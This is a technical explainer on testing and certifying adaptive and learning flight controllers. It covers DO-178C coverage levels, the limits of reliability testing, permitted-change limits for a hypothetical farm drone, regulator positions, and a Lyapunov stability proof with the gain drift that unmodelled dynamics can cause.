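# Testing aircraft systems that learn: methods beyond input-output checks

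## Learning aircraft systems and the limits of input-output testing

Some aircraft systems change their behaviour with experience, in flight as they adjust their own settings or between flights when engineers retrain them. Engineers normally check avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, by input-output testing, in which they feed the system chosen inputs and judge only whether the outputs are acceptable. If the system changes, the results describe only how it behaved on the day of the test. In *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a US research agenda for aircraft and air traffic systems that need less and less human control, a National Research Council committee called for "methodologies beyond input-output testing".

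Engineers have studied one kind of learning system, the adaptive flight controller, for decades. An ordinary flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot commanded and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the error. Designers fix the constants of proportion, called gains, in advance. An adaptive controller adjusts its gains, or the weights of a small neural network, from the errors it measures. If part of an elevator breaks off, the nose rises more slowly than the controller's model predicts, and the controller raises the gain until the motion matches the prediction. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues) lists vehicle recovery and flight in changing or poorly defined conditions among the proposed uses. NASA has flown a learning controller on a modified F-15. Industrial plants and missiles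 already used adaptive systems, but civil aviation did not, when Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues wrote *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

To build a camera system that finds the runway, engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images. After installing it, they collect new images from service, and some months later they retrain the network and release a new version. The network does not change between releases. An agent that learns in the air keeps changing as it operates. For example, a survey drone might try several approach paths to its landing pad, record how much battery each one used, and fly the one that used the least more and more often.

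The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) draws the distinction that matters most for testing, between learned and learning systems. The runway network is a learned system because its training ends before use, it stays fixed in operation, and each new version goes through a safety assessment before release. The adaptive controller and the drone are learning systems, which keep changing in operation. The FAA still treats learning systems as a research topic. Because nobody can assess every version of such a system, the agency concludes that assurance has to address the learning itself. This involves two things with no counterpart in ordinary avionics: the learning rule, which is the procedure by which experience changes the system's internal values, and the learning history, which is the sequence of experiences that brought the system to its present state.

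### How engineers test avionics

Developers normally get airborne software certified by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes it as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance. The work required of an applicant depends on the software's design assurance level, which is based on a safety assessment of the worst effect a failure could have: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety.

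An aircraft might be required to sound a warning when it is below 50 feet with the landing gear up. To test this, a tester writes a script that sets the altitude to 49, 50 and 51 feet, with the gear up and then down, and compares the outputs with the requirement. The tester then adds robustness cases, such as a negative altitude or a missing signal. Next, engineers do structural coverage analysis to see which parts of the code the tests have exercised. Where coverage is incomplete, they add requirements-based tests, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes.

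The amount of testing grows with the level. Level E needs none, and at level D verification is based on tests against the requirements, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. At level C the tests must also execute every statement in the code, and at level B they must make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the gear warning that takes three tests: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (no warning) and low with the gear down (no warning). Engineers also trace every piece of code to a requirement and remove dead code.

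All this assumes that somebody can specify, predict and check correct behaviour before the aircraft goes into operation. Wilkinson and colleagues say that system safety requirements are generally based on this assumption. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2013 report for NASA, attributes the difficulty with adaptive software to the same assumption, because the testing methods in DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B, assume that the software does not adapt. In the National Research Council committee's comparison, behaviour that comes from experience instead of design "never" occurs in advanced automation but "usually" occurs in advanced autonomy.

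### How far hours of testing reach

For the most critical functions, whether or not they learn, test running cannot replace requirements and code analysis because it would take too many hours without a failure. Suppose failures arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For a thousand hours, that bound is about 0.003 failures per hour.

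Designers of life-critical systems have often aimed for about one failure per billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate of 10^−9 this way would therefore take 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 would have to fly continuously for about 34 years without a failure.

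Butler and Finelli made the same case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^−9 per hour, and calculated that a tester should expect to wait 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, for one failure. They then considered ways around this, including fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They tried this on data from a program whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. At ten inputs a second, their target is about 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. The fitted trend reaches that target after 23 bugs are removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

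Alternatively, several teams could write the program separately and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, two will very rarely fail together, but testers would have to demonstrate that independence. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that coincident errors were far more common than independence predicts.

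Faster computers have weakened one part of the argument. Ten thousand processors, each simulating flight at 100 times real speed, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. But the bound would hold only for the simulated aircraft in the simulated weather, and a claim of one in a billion needs a simulator that leaves out nothing important, however rare. It is hard to see how anyone could check that without the real flight hours that the simulator was supposed to replace.

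Civil aviation has therefore relied heavily on evidence about how engineers built the software, such as records tracing requirements to code. Part of that evidence is also unavailable for a trained network.

### Obstacles that a fixed network shares

The most obvious difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A system with twelve sensors, each read at ten levels, has 10^12 combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a thousand tests a second. A thirteenth sensor would raise that to about 320 years, so a computer ten times faster would offset only one more sensor. Each piece of optional equipment doubles the count again. Conventional software can have as many inputs, but testers can group them. The code for the gear warning has a boundary at 50 feet, so one test at 2,000 feet can reasonably stand for every altitude well above that boundary. Testers cannot see such boundaries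 in a trained network, and two images that look alike to them may fall on opposite sides of one.

Learned systems also lack detailed requirements to test against. A designer can write that the system shall find the runway. In ordinary engineering, designers break that requirement into smaller ones, each traceable to the one above, until they describe the code. The FAA explains in its roadmap that a trained network breaks these links because the lowest-level requirement is the trained algorithm itself, perhaps thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic. Structural coverage also loses most of its value. The program that runs a simple network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a handful of images may execute every line even if the weights are bad. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) finds that even top-level requirements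 are a problem, because people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, and "reasonable" is very hard to write down as a set of requirements.

Randomness is different from learning, though the two are easily confused. *Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Helle, Schamai and Strobel, 2016) classes changes of behaviour through learning as "non-deterministic behaviour". The National Research Council committee defines a nondeterministic system as one that does not always respond in the same way to identical inputs, and says it may or may not be adaptive. The committee's usage is better for testers. Gusts, sensor noise and the timing of messages between processors can make a fixed network pass a landing scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating the test addresses this because every run samples the same system. If the failure occurs once in a thousand runs, about 3,000 runs give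 a 95% chance of seeing it, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule.

### Obstacles that come only with continued learning

A hypothetical controller has a single gain, which starts at 1.0. After each flight, its learning rule moves the gain halfway towards the value that would have suited that flight, which is 0.8 for a light load and 1.4 for a heavy one. If one aircraft flies with a light load and then a heavy one, its gain moves to 0.9 and then to 1.15. If a second aircraft makes the same two flights in the opposite order, its gain moves to 1.2 and then to 1.0. A command that moves the elevator 2 degrees on the second aircraft now moves it 2.3 degrees on the first, even though nothing random has happened to either.

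The output of a system that learns depends on its learning history as well as its current input. The National Research Council committee therefore held that conventional verification, which relies on a predictable output for a given input, is incompatible with adaptive systems. Helle and colleagues point out that a system that passes a test today may not pass the same test on the next run. If learning stays switched on, the test itself may change the system. Engineers can avoid that by testing a snapshot, a copy of the system frozen at one point in its learning, but the result then applies only to that snapshot.

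A complete test would need a snapshot of the system after every possible flight history, because each history may leave different values inside the system. If flights are sorted into only ten kinds (calm cruise, gusty approach, heavy load, icing and so on), an aircraft that makes 20 flights has 10^20 possible histories. A test suite that needs one run on a fixed system would therefore need 10^20 runs. If each run took one second, a million computers would take about 3 million years to finish.

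That count is an upper limit on the number of distinct states the system could reach, because many histories may end in nearly the same state, and under some learning rules the order of flights makes no difference. If the rule averaged over all past flights, for example, only the number of flights of each kind would matter, and the 10^20 histories would reduce to 10,015,005 cases. Testers have to study the learning rule to find this out, because outputs from a sample of snapshots cannot establish it.

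Continued learning also undermines the 3/n rule, which assumes a constant failure rate. A thousand failure-free hours on a learning system are spread across many slightly different versions, and the latest version has only a few of those hours. Butler and Finelli explain in a footnote that if the failure rate changes, testers would have to put the system into a random state for each moment of interest and give it random inputs in that state. This would require even more testing than the constant-rate case, which Butler and Finelli had already found infeasible.

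A further difficulty is that the system's own actions affect what it learns next. Suppose the survey drone has two approach paths, and the steep one uses 5% of the battery on average while the shallow one uses 6%. On the first steep approach, a gust raises the battery use to 9%. The shallow path now appears to use less, so the drone flies it every time and never corrects the misleading figure for the steep path. After a thousand flights, the drone has a long, clean record on the shallow path but only one reading on the steep path, which it will need if a crane blocks the shallow one. A rule that retried the steep path occasionally would correct the figure, but it would require deliberately flying approaches that the drone rates as worse.

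A scripted test misses this kind of error because its inputs are fixed beforehand and don't respond to what the drone does. Testers need a simulation or a real flight in which the drone's actions affect its later inputs, and they have to run it long enough for the learning to go wrong. A retrained network can develop the same problem more slowly if engineers retrain it on data from flights it guided, but they can at least inspect the data and the new version before release.

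### What the committee asked for in 2014

The National Research Council committee proposed eight research projects and judged four of them the most urgent and most difficult. One of the four was to characterise and bound the behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems over their complete life cycle, which included developing methodologies beyond input-output testing. The project also included better mathematical models of learning processes, since the usual linear models with normally distributed uncertainty often leave out too much. Other tasks covered performance criteria such as stability, robustness and resilience, and a study of how people now keep these systems within limits and how machines might take over that work.

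The committee based its call on the size of the testing problem. Testers run large sets of scripts to cover the expected inputs and configurations, and the committee judged that more computing power cannot keep up with exponential growth in the possible behaviours. This argument applies to any complex system, including one that never learns. In a separate chapter on barriers, the committee notes that a learning system's responses to the same inputs vary over time. For learning systems this seems the more serious problem, because better sampling can help with the number of behaviours but does little when the system has changed since it was sampled.

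The committee did not specify what the new methods should be, but it sketched some directions in its project on certification. These included continuous retesting of nondeterministic systems and assessment by examiners, roughly as civil aviation assesses people.

### What input-output tests still show

Tests are still necessary. Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, writes that in aviation testing "remains a centerpiece of compliance", even though applicants may also rely on analysis, inspection or the architecture of a system. For any kind of system, a failed test proves that the tested snapshot responded wrongly to that input. Passed tests are weaker evidence, but they can check much that learning does not change, such as whether the code for the learning rule computes what its designers specified, whether outputs arrive on time, and what happens when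 a sensor signal drops out. The conventional parts around a learning component, such as a fallback controller, can go through DO-178C as usual.

Reliability can also be measured when the required level is less demanding. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 10^−7 per hour, and they accept that experiments can produce useful data above that rate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only "relatively modest" levels can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

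Suppose the operator of a small drone needs to show no more than one loss of control in 10,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, that takes 30,000 flight hours without a loss of control, or 300 hours each for a hundred drones. The result holds for a learned system if the version stays fixed and the test flights resemble the flights in service. If the drones keep learning, the same hours give no firm bound on next month's behaviour. Running the same test suite on successive snapshots of the system will still show whether its behaviour has changed in the scenarios the suite contains.

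## Deciding what may change in service and what must be shown

Before anyone writes a test, an assurance team can make a learning system easier to check by restricting what it may learn. The team has to decide what may change, when, how far and how fast, how much the learned part can affect the aircraft, and who approves the result. Each of these decisions affects the evidence the team must produce.

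### What may change

Gain scheduling gives a controller some flexibility without any learning. Engineers work out a set of gains for each combination of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer looks up the set that fits the current conditions. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that engineers can verify each set in the same way as any fixed controller. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count this as adaptation, because the computer only picks from values worked out beforehand.

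If only gains or network weights may change, the controller's structure stays fixed, so engineers can write down its equations and analyse them. But the work grows quickly with the number of adjustable values. If they check each value at 13 points, two gains give 169 combinations and fifty weights give about 5 × 10^55.

Letting the structure itself change is even harder. A network that adds neurons during operation can grow until the computer can no longer finish its calculations in time. When choosing an example to study in detail, Wilkinson and colleagues excluded self-modifying code and genetic algorithms (which produce new solutions by random mutation and selection) because both looked extremely difficult to model.

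There is a strong case for keeping the goals fixed. Many adaptive controllers contain a reference model, which describes how the aircraft should respond, and a learning rule designed to reduce the difference between that response and the real one. If the system could change the reference model, it could reduce the difference by lowering the standard, and testers would have no fixed standard to judge it against.

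### When it may change

A system that changes only when a new version is released is a learned system. The FAA notes that having to assess each version limits how often a manufacturer can issue updates. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the applicant should show the updating mechanism is off, so that the system cannot start learning by accident.

A team could also let the system compute new values in flight but install them only on the ground. Each flight would then use one fixed set of values, which an automatic test suite could check before take-off. The suite would cover only a limited set of scenarios, but the team would not have to show that the controller behaves well while it is changing.

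Learning in flight does require that evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues studied a compromise in which the controller learns in the background but uses its new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a fault report from the aircraft's health monitoring. In normal flight, the aircraft therefore has a fixed controller. The difficulty is then to ensure that the trigger fires when the aircraft is damaged and not otherwise.

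In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers an automatic switch to a controller for damaged aircraft "impossible to certify" and expects pilots would never use a manual switch. Jacklin is more hopeful about a manual switch, which might place the controller in a lower safety category as a pilot's aid. He cites as precedent a Garmin autopilot for Cirrus aircraft, whose wings-level button can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. But that autopilot is conventional, so it is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a controller that learns.

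### Range, speed and authority

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend confining every learned value to a known range that engineers can verify. This gives analysts a definite region to reason about, regardless of the system's learning history. Complete testing is still impossible, since even a narrow range of real numbers contains infinitely many values.

A controller that adapts quickly can overshoot or oscillate while it adapts, but one that adapts slowly may help too late. The team therefore has to set the limit for adaptation speed according to what the controller must compensate for. It can take half a minute to compensate for a heavier payload, but it has to compensate for a broken elevator in less time.

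The evidence needed also depends on what the learned value controls. If it only improves efficiency, Wilkinson and colleagues see little safety concern, provided that a monitor replaces any value outside the safe range with a fixed one, such as the midpoint. The team has to show that the range is safe and that the jump to the fixed value does no harm. If the learned value feeds the flight control law, an error inside the permitted range can make the aircraft less stable, and the jump may be dangerous.

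The most demanding case is a controller that resets its own gains after severe damage. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that there may be no workable limits and no backup that could fly the damaged aircraft. The safety argument may then rest entirely on analysis done before the system enters service.

### Who approves a change

The FAA treats AI as a tool and holds the designer responsible for how it performs, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. On this view, a learning rule cannot approve its own changes. A designer who allows learning in flight is in effect approving in advance every state within the limits, and needs evidence for all of them. If changes are made between flights instead, a technician could accept or reject each new snapshot, but only if the designer has supplied a test the technician can run and a clear standard for passing it.

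### Safety objectives for an adaptive controller

Wilkinson and colleagues examined how far DO-178C could cover a system that learns. They sorted adaptive systems by purpose (control, monitoring or planning), by where and when they adapt, and by how they learn. They judged a general answer infeasible because the systems varied so much, so they worked with the triggered flight controller described above. They concluded that software assurance alone could not make it safe, and set five objectives for the system as a whole.

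The main task is to ensure, during development, that the learning is stable and converges, meaning that the adjustments settle on good values. Engineers write down the assumptions this depends on, such as how the aircraft responds to its controls, and set limits on learned values, convergence time and computer use. They also specify monitors to detect when an assumption or limit is breached, and the recovery that should follow.

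Another objective is to maintain those guarantees during operation. Suggested techniques include limits on inputs and learned values, and a confidence measure, which is a number computed in flight that estimates how reliable the learned part is. The controller must also take control only when appropriate, so it needs explicit rules for engaging and disengaging.

Switching controllers must not jolt the aircraft, so Wilkinson and colleagues suggest fading from one to the other. They also suggest letting the system learn before the trigger, so that it does not have to move the aircraft about to learn after it takes over.

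Lastly, the controller must not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution when there is nothing useful to learn. A dead band, which switches learning off when the signals are small, can prevent this. But it also limits the benefit of learning before the trigger, because an aircraft in calm cruise produces few signals large enough to learn from.

### Which DO-178C objectives survive

Wilkinson and colleagues then went through the DO-178C objectives for the same controller. Jacklin had already listed 25 things an applicant must provide under the older DO-178B and marked six as harder for adaptive systems.

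| Task | Jacklin | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the executable code | No harder | No harder |
| Follow design and coding standards | No harder | Perhaps no harder |
| Report test results | No harder | Possibly no harder |
| Write the requirements | Harder | Harder |
| Write test cases and procedures | Harder | Harder |
| Trace code to requirements | No harder | Harder |
| Qualify software tools | No harder | Harder for some tools |

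The tasks that still apply concern the program, which stays the same while its stored values change. Partitioning, which keeps a fault in one program from corrupting another, may also be no harder.

The difficulties start with requirements, because engineers have to break "the controller shall remain stable" into smaller requirements for the code that preserve stability while the learned values keep changing. The disagreement over traceability in the table probably comes from asking different questions. An engineer can easily trace the line that updates a gain to a requirement to update the gain, which is enough for the document on Jacklin's list. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether the trace covers everything the controller might do, and an engineer cannot tell from that line what the gain will be after 500 flights.

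Testing has a similar problem, because a tester needs to know the correct output in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues note that their controller is deterministic once all its starting conditions, including the learned values, are known. A tester can therefore load a chosen set of learned values along with the inputs and predict the result, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. Timing is also hard to test, since the longest calculation may occur only in a rare learned state.

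Structural coverage fails most clearly, because full coverage of the code at a gain of 1.0 reveals nothing about how it behaves at a gain of 1.4. Wilkinson and colleagues called for a new measure of how much of the space of learned values the engineers have checked, and a way to divide that space into a manageable number of regions that behave alike. They knew of no technique for either. They also ran short of resources before finishing the exercise, so they reached no verdict on a few objectives, such as checking code that the compiler adds.

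Jacklin's other gaps concern judgement more than software. Engineers measure a fixed controller's safety reserve by its gain and phase margins, which are how much stronger or later its response could become before the aircraft became unstable. An adaptive controller's gains keep changing, so its margins have no settled value. Some developers had argued that adaptive software could satisfy every DO-178B guideline with existing methods. Jacklin replied that an applicant could certainly write the documents, but DO-178B offers no way to measure whether they are adequate, and there was no approved adaptive controller to compare against.

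Jacklin also saw a problem with redundancy. Designers often run two dissimilar programs and compare their outputs, but two learning controllers may produce different outputs before reaching the same result. Record-keeping was another weakness, because engineers tend to adjust a design in simulation until it works and lose the history of what failed.

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), by a team from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT, instead groups the gaps by type of algorithm. It includes AI that would make decisions now left to pilots. An applicant can use Jacklin's list to see which documents will cause trouble, but grouping by algorithm is more useful earlier, when the applicant can still choose a design that is easier to certify.

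### Writing the operational design domain

Jacklin thought engineers could close the reliability gap only by monitoring the controller in flight or reducing what it is required to do. To reduce the requirements, they start with the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a trained network, they also use this domain to judge whether the training data are complete and representative.

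A useful domain consists of measurable quantities, each with a minimum and a maximum. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests that small networks with a few such inputs could be approved even for the most critical functions if engineers justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Camera images do not fit this description because nobody can define the permitted views of a runway with a few numbers.

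For a hypothetical 6 kg fixed-wing drone that surveys farmland, a first draft of the operating limits might allow a loaded weight of 5 to 7 kg, an airspeed of 14 to 26 metres per second, a height of up to 120 metres and winds of up to 10 metres per second, but no ice. All the figures are invented.

The draft contains an error. If the drone stalls at 12 metres per second when it weighs 5 kg, it stalls at about 14.2 when it weighs 7 kg, because stall speed rises with the square root of weight. A fully loaded drone at the minimum permitted airspeed would stall. The domain has to limit airspeed and weight together, for example by requiring an airspeed of at least 1.2 times the stall speed for the actual weight. That gives a minimum of 14.4 metres per second for the lightest drone and about 17 for the heaviest.

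Each limit also needs someone or something to enforce it. The drone can measure its airspeed and height, but if it cannot detect ice or weigh itself, the operator has to check for ice and weigh the drone before take-off. For a learning system, the team should say where in the domain learning is allowed, which may be only part of it. For example, the drone might have to fly through turbulence near the ground without being allowed to learn from it.

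### A permitted-change statement for a small drone

The same drone has an adaptive controller with one gain for pitch and one for roll, each with an approved value of 1.00. The team could record its decisions as follows, again with invented limits.

| Subject | Permitted change | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The pitch and roll gains only | The learning code cannot alter any other stored value |
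| Range | 0.80 to 1.40 | The drone flies safely with every pair of gains, throughout the domain |
| Speed | At most 0.02 per second | The drone stays stable while the gains move |
| Conditions | Height above 30 metres, valid sensors, and a turning-rate error above 0.5 degrees per second | Sensor noise alone does not move the gains |
| Next flight | Starting gains within 0.10 of the approved value | Take-off is safe with every permitted starting pair |
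| Authority | At most 3 degrees added to or taken from any control surface movement | A wrong correction of 3 degrees does not cause a loss of control |
| Breach | Fade to the approved gains over 2 seconds and stop learning | The return does not upset the drone |
| Approval | The manufacturer sets the limits, and a technician must inspect the drone before learning resumes | The drone records every change and every breach |

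The limit on how fast a gain can change, 0.02 per second, largely determines which problems the controller can handle. Moving a gain from 1.00 to 1.40 takes 20 seconds, which is fast enough to adjust to a heavier camera. In the first 2 seconds after an elevator breaks, the gain can move by only 0.04. The team could raise the limit to 0.2 per second, but then one misleading second in a gust could move the gain by 0.2 instead of 0.02.

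Small differences in wording matter too. The statement limits starting gains relative to the approved value, so no flight can begin with a gain above 1.10. If it instead allowed a change of 0.10 from the previous flight, the starting gain could reach 1.40 after four flights.

The range also makes a simulation campaign practical. At a spacing of 0.05, each gain has 13 values, which gives 169 pairs. Five airspeeds, three weights and three balance positions make 45 flight conditions, so testing every pair in every condition takes 7,605 runs. At one minute each, that is about 127 hours of simulated flight, which a single computer running at 100 times real time could finish in under two hours.

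These runs would remove the need to test an endless number of learning histories, because every permitted history ends with a pair of gains inside the range. They would not rule out dangerous behavior between the grid points, or instability while the gains are changing, which can occur even if the controller is stable at every fixed pair of gains. Both problems call for mathematical analysis of the learning rule.

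The drone's low risk also makes approval easier. The FAA suggests that design assurance level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could cause a loss of control. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at that level, so the lack of a coverage measure for learned values would not by itself block approval.

### Where regulators stand

Wilkinson and colleagues thought their approach would fit within the existing regulations without major change. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA was less confident and said learning systems might need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification. The two positions are compatible because Wilkinson and colleagues studied one tightly limited controller, while the FAA was considering learning systems in general.

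The FAA gave learning systems a lower priority. In July 2024 it expected their assurance to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

The European regulator, EASA, also started with systems that stop learning before approval. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) excludes models that learn in operation. A formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in 2025. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which was open for comment until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This addition does not by itself permit learning in service, because developers can train such a system in a simulator and freeze it before release.

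Industry has also concentrated on learned systems. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been developing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, developers define the operational design domain, prepare data and train the model. They then check how the trained model handles new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the edge of the domain, and implement it as ordinary software. Training ends before verification begins, so the process would need a substantial addition to cover a controller that learns in flight.

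### Whether to forbid learning in service

The simplest policy is to allow changes only through new releases, so that every version can be inspected. Even without learning in service, gain scheduling can handle almost any set of conditions that engineers can list in advance, and retraining can incorporate lessons from service into later releases. Jacklin reports a general view that designers should use a non-adaptive controller whenever one performs acceptably. A malfunction in a learning controller could also make a healthy aircraft impossible to fly.

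The best argument against banning learning in service is that an aircraft may be damaged in flight. Nobody can list every way a wing or control surface might break, and a controller designed for the intact aircraft may not be able to fly the damaged one. Preventing the controller from learning could then lead to the loss of the aircraft. Fixed controllers also have a smaller, everyday drawback, since designers make them conservative enough to work across a whole range of conditions, which limits their performance.

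The damage argument is hard to demonstrate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose damage that the fixed controller cannot handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and a learning controller would save half of those aircraft. It would prevent one loss every 20 million hours, so to be worth having, it must cause fewer losses than that on healthy aircraft. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this through flight alone would take 60 million hours without such a loss, even if the controller never changed.

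For airliners, then, a ban on learning in flight control seems right until analysis can supply the evidence of safety that flight hours cannot. The case for a ban is much weaker for the farm drone, which flies over empty fields and adjusts two gains within narrow limits. The FAA would also like to get early experience with AI on small uncrewed aircraft.

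## Analysing the stability and convergence of the learning rule

The farm drone's simulations held each pair of gains fixed. To find out what happens while the gains change, engineers analyse the learning rule. They treat the gains as variables, like airspeed or pitch rate, and write equations for the aircraft and the rule together. They then prove that a property holds for every solution, so one proof covers every learning history the equations allow.

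A system is stable if a small disturbance has only a small effect, like a nudge to a marble at the bottom of a bowl. It converges if it also settles, as the marble does when friction brings it to rest. In a learning controller, engineers want the tracking error to shrink to zero, and they may also want the gains to approach their correct values. Robustness is how far the real aircraft can differ from the equations that model it before the system becomes unstable.

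### A proof for one gain

Let x be an aircraft's pitch rate, which is how fast its nose is rising, and let a prime mark a rate of change. The aircraft obeys

x' = ax + u

where u is the control input and a is a fixed number that the designer does not know. If a is positive, a disturbance grows when nobody corrects it. The reference model is

xm' = −m·xm + r

where r is the pilot's command and m is a positive number that the designer chooses. The control is u = −kx + r, with one adjustable gain k. A designer who knew a would set k to k* = a + m, because the aircraft would then obey x' = −mx + r, exactly like the model. Since a is unknown, the controller starts from a guess and changes k by the learning rule

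k' = g·e·x

where e = x − xm is the tracking error and g sets the speed of learning. If the nose is rising faster than it should, e and x are both positive, so the gain goes up and the controller resists the motion more strongly.

Subtracting the model from the aircraft gives e' = (a − k)x + m·xm. Replacing xm with x − e turns this into

e' = −m·e − (k − k*)x

The proof uses a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It needs a quantity that is zero when everything is right, positive otherwise, and never increasing, like the height of the marble in the bowl. A suitable choice here is

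V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is V' = e·e' + (k − k*)k'/g. Substituting the expressions for e' and k' gives

V' = −m·e² − (k − k*)e·x + (k − k*)e·x = −m·e²

The exact form of the learning rule makes the two terms containing the unknown k* cancel. Since m is positive, V can never rise.

The error e and the gain therefore both stay within limits set by the starting value of V. The error also shrinks to zero. V falls at the rate m·e² and cannot go below zero, so the integral of e² over all time is at most V(0)/m. If the pilot's command is bounded, the rate at which e can change is limited, so the integral can be finite only if e tends to zero. These results hold for any a, any starting gain and any bounded command.

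### Why the gain may settle on the wrong value

Nothing in the proof forces k to reach k*. Once e is zero, the gain stops moving, whatever its value.

Suppose a = 1, m = 2 and g = 1, so the correct gain is 3. Two identical aircraft start with a gain of 0 and no pilot command. A gust gives aircraft A a pitch rate of 0.75 degrees per second and aircraft B a pitch rate of 2.4. Solving the equations exactly gives a final gain of a + √((k(0) − a)² + g·x(0)²).

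| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate after the gust | 0.75 | 2.40 |
| Largest pitch rate reached | 1.25 | 2.60 |
| Pitch rate after 5 seconds | 0.014 | under 0.001 |
| Final gain | 2.25 | 3.60 |

Both aircraft end with almost no error, but neither has the correct gain. B will damp the next gust about twice as fast as A, yet a tester who looked only at the final errors would call them equivalent.

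For the gain to settle at 3, the aircraft has to keep moving, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. With one gain, this means that for some length of time T and some positive number α, the integral of x² over every period of length T is at least α. A steady non-zero command is enough, because x then settles at a non-zero value where any error in the gain causes a tracking error. With two gains, a steady command may not be enough, since an error in one can cancel the effect of an error in the other.

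Larger systems have the same problem. As Jacklin points out, determining six weights takes at least six independent sets of inputs, and two accelerometers on the same wing may supply nearly the same information. Good control also leaves less to learn from, because an aircraft that tracks well produces little error. Engineers can add a small test signal to the controls, but this disturbs steady flight.

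The proof also gives no useful guarantee of speed. Aircraft A's pitch rate rose from 0.75 to 1.25 before the controller stopped the rise, while the upper bound derived from V was about 3.1. If the structure could withstand a pitch rate of only 2, the aircraft would still have been safe, but the proof would not show it.

Jacklin's more serious objection is that damage may change the equations on which the proof depends. If a broken elevator changes only a, k* moves and V jumps to a new value, but the proof applies again from there. If a bent wing makes the aircraft roll whenever it pitches, however, the single equation for x no longer describes the aircraft's motion, and the proof does not apply.

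Jacklin also doubts that certification officials will give much weight to a proof that only control specialists can follow, and expects high-fidelity simulation to provide more of the evidence. Proofs for real aircraft are much harder than the one above, and the Lyapunov analysis for NASA's learning F-15 was inconclusive. Even so, the method provides a quantity worth watching, and some in-flight monitors check for a rise in something like V.

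### Unmodelled dynamics and gain drift

In the proof, the control input acts on the aircraft instantly and exactly. In a real aircraft it passes through a computer, an actuator and a structure that bends. If h is the difference between the input the controller asked for and the one that took effect, the same calculation gives

V' = −m·e² + e·h

Now V can rise whenever h is larger than m·e in size, and nothing in this expression pulls the gain back.

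Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Their plant was nearly as simple as the one above, but it had an extra fast, well-damped response. They assumed the controller's designer had left this response out of the model, as designers often do with actuators. In the simplified model, the ideal feedback gain was 1, and raising the gain could never cause instability. With the extra response included, any fixed gain above about 17 makes the system unstable.

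The first test used a command that oscillated about 2.6 times a second. At that frequency, the extra lag made the controller's corrections push in the wrong direction, and the output and the gains grew steadily until the system became unstable. The system stayed stable when the command oscillated more slowly, at about 1.3 times a second.

A designer can keep troublesome frequencies out of the pilot's commands, but the instability in their other result is harder to avoid because it involves disturbances the designer does not control. They held the command constant and added a small oscillation to the measured output at the slower, apparently harmless frequency. The output seemed to settle, but the gain kept rising slowly until the system failed. A constant disturbance had the same effect. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this slow instability as a new phenomenon, not observed in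 feedback systems with fixed parameters.

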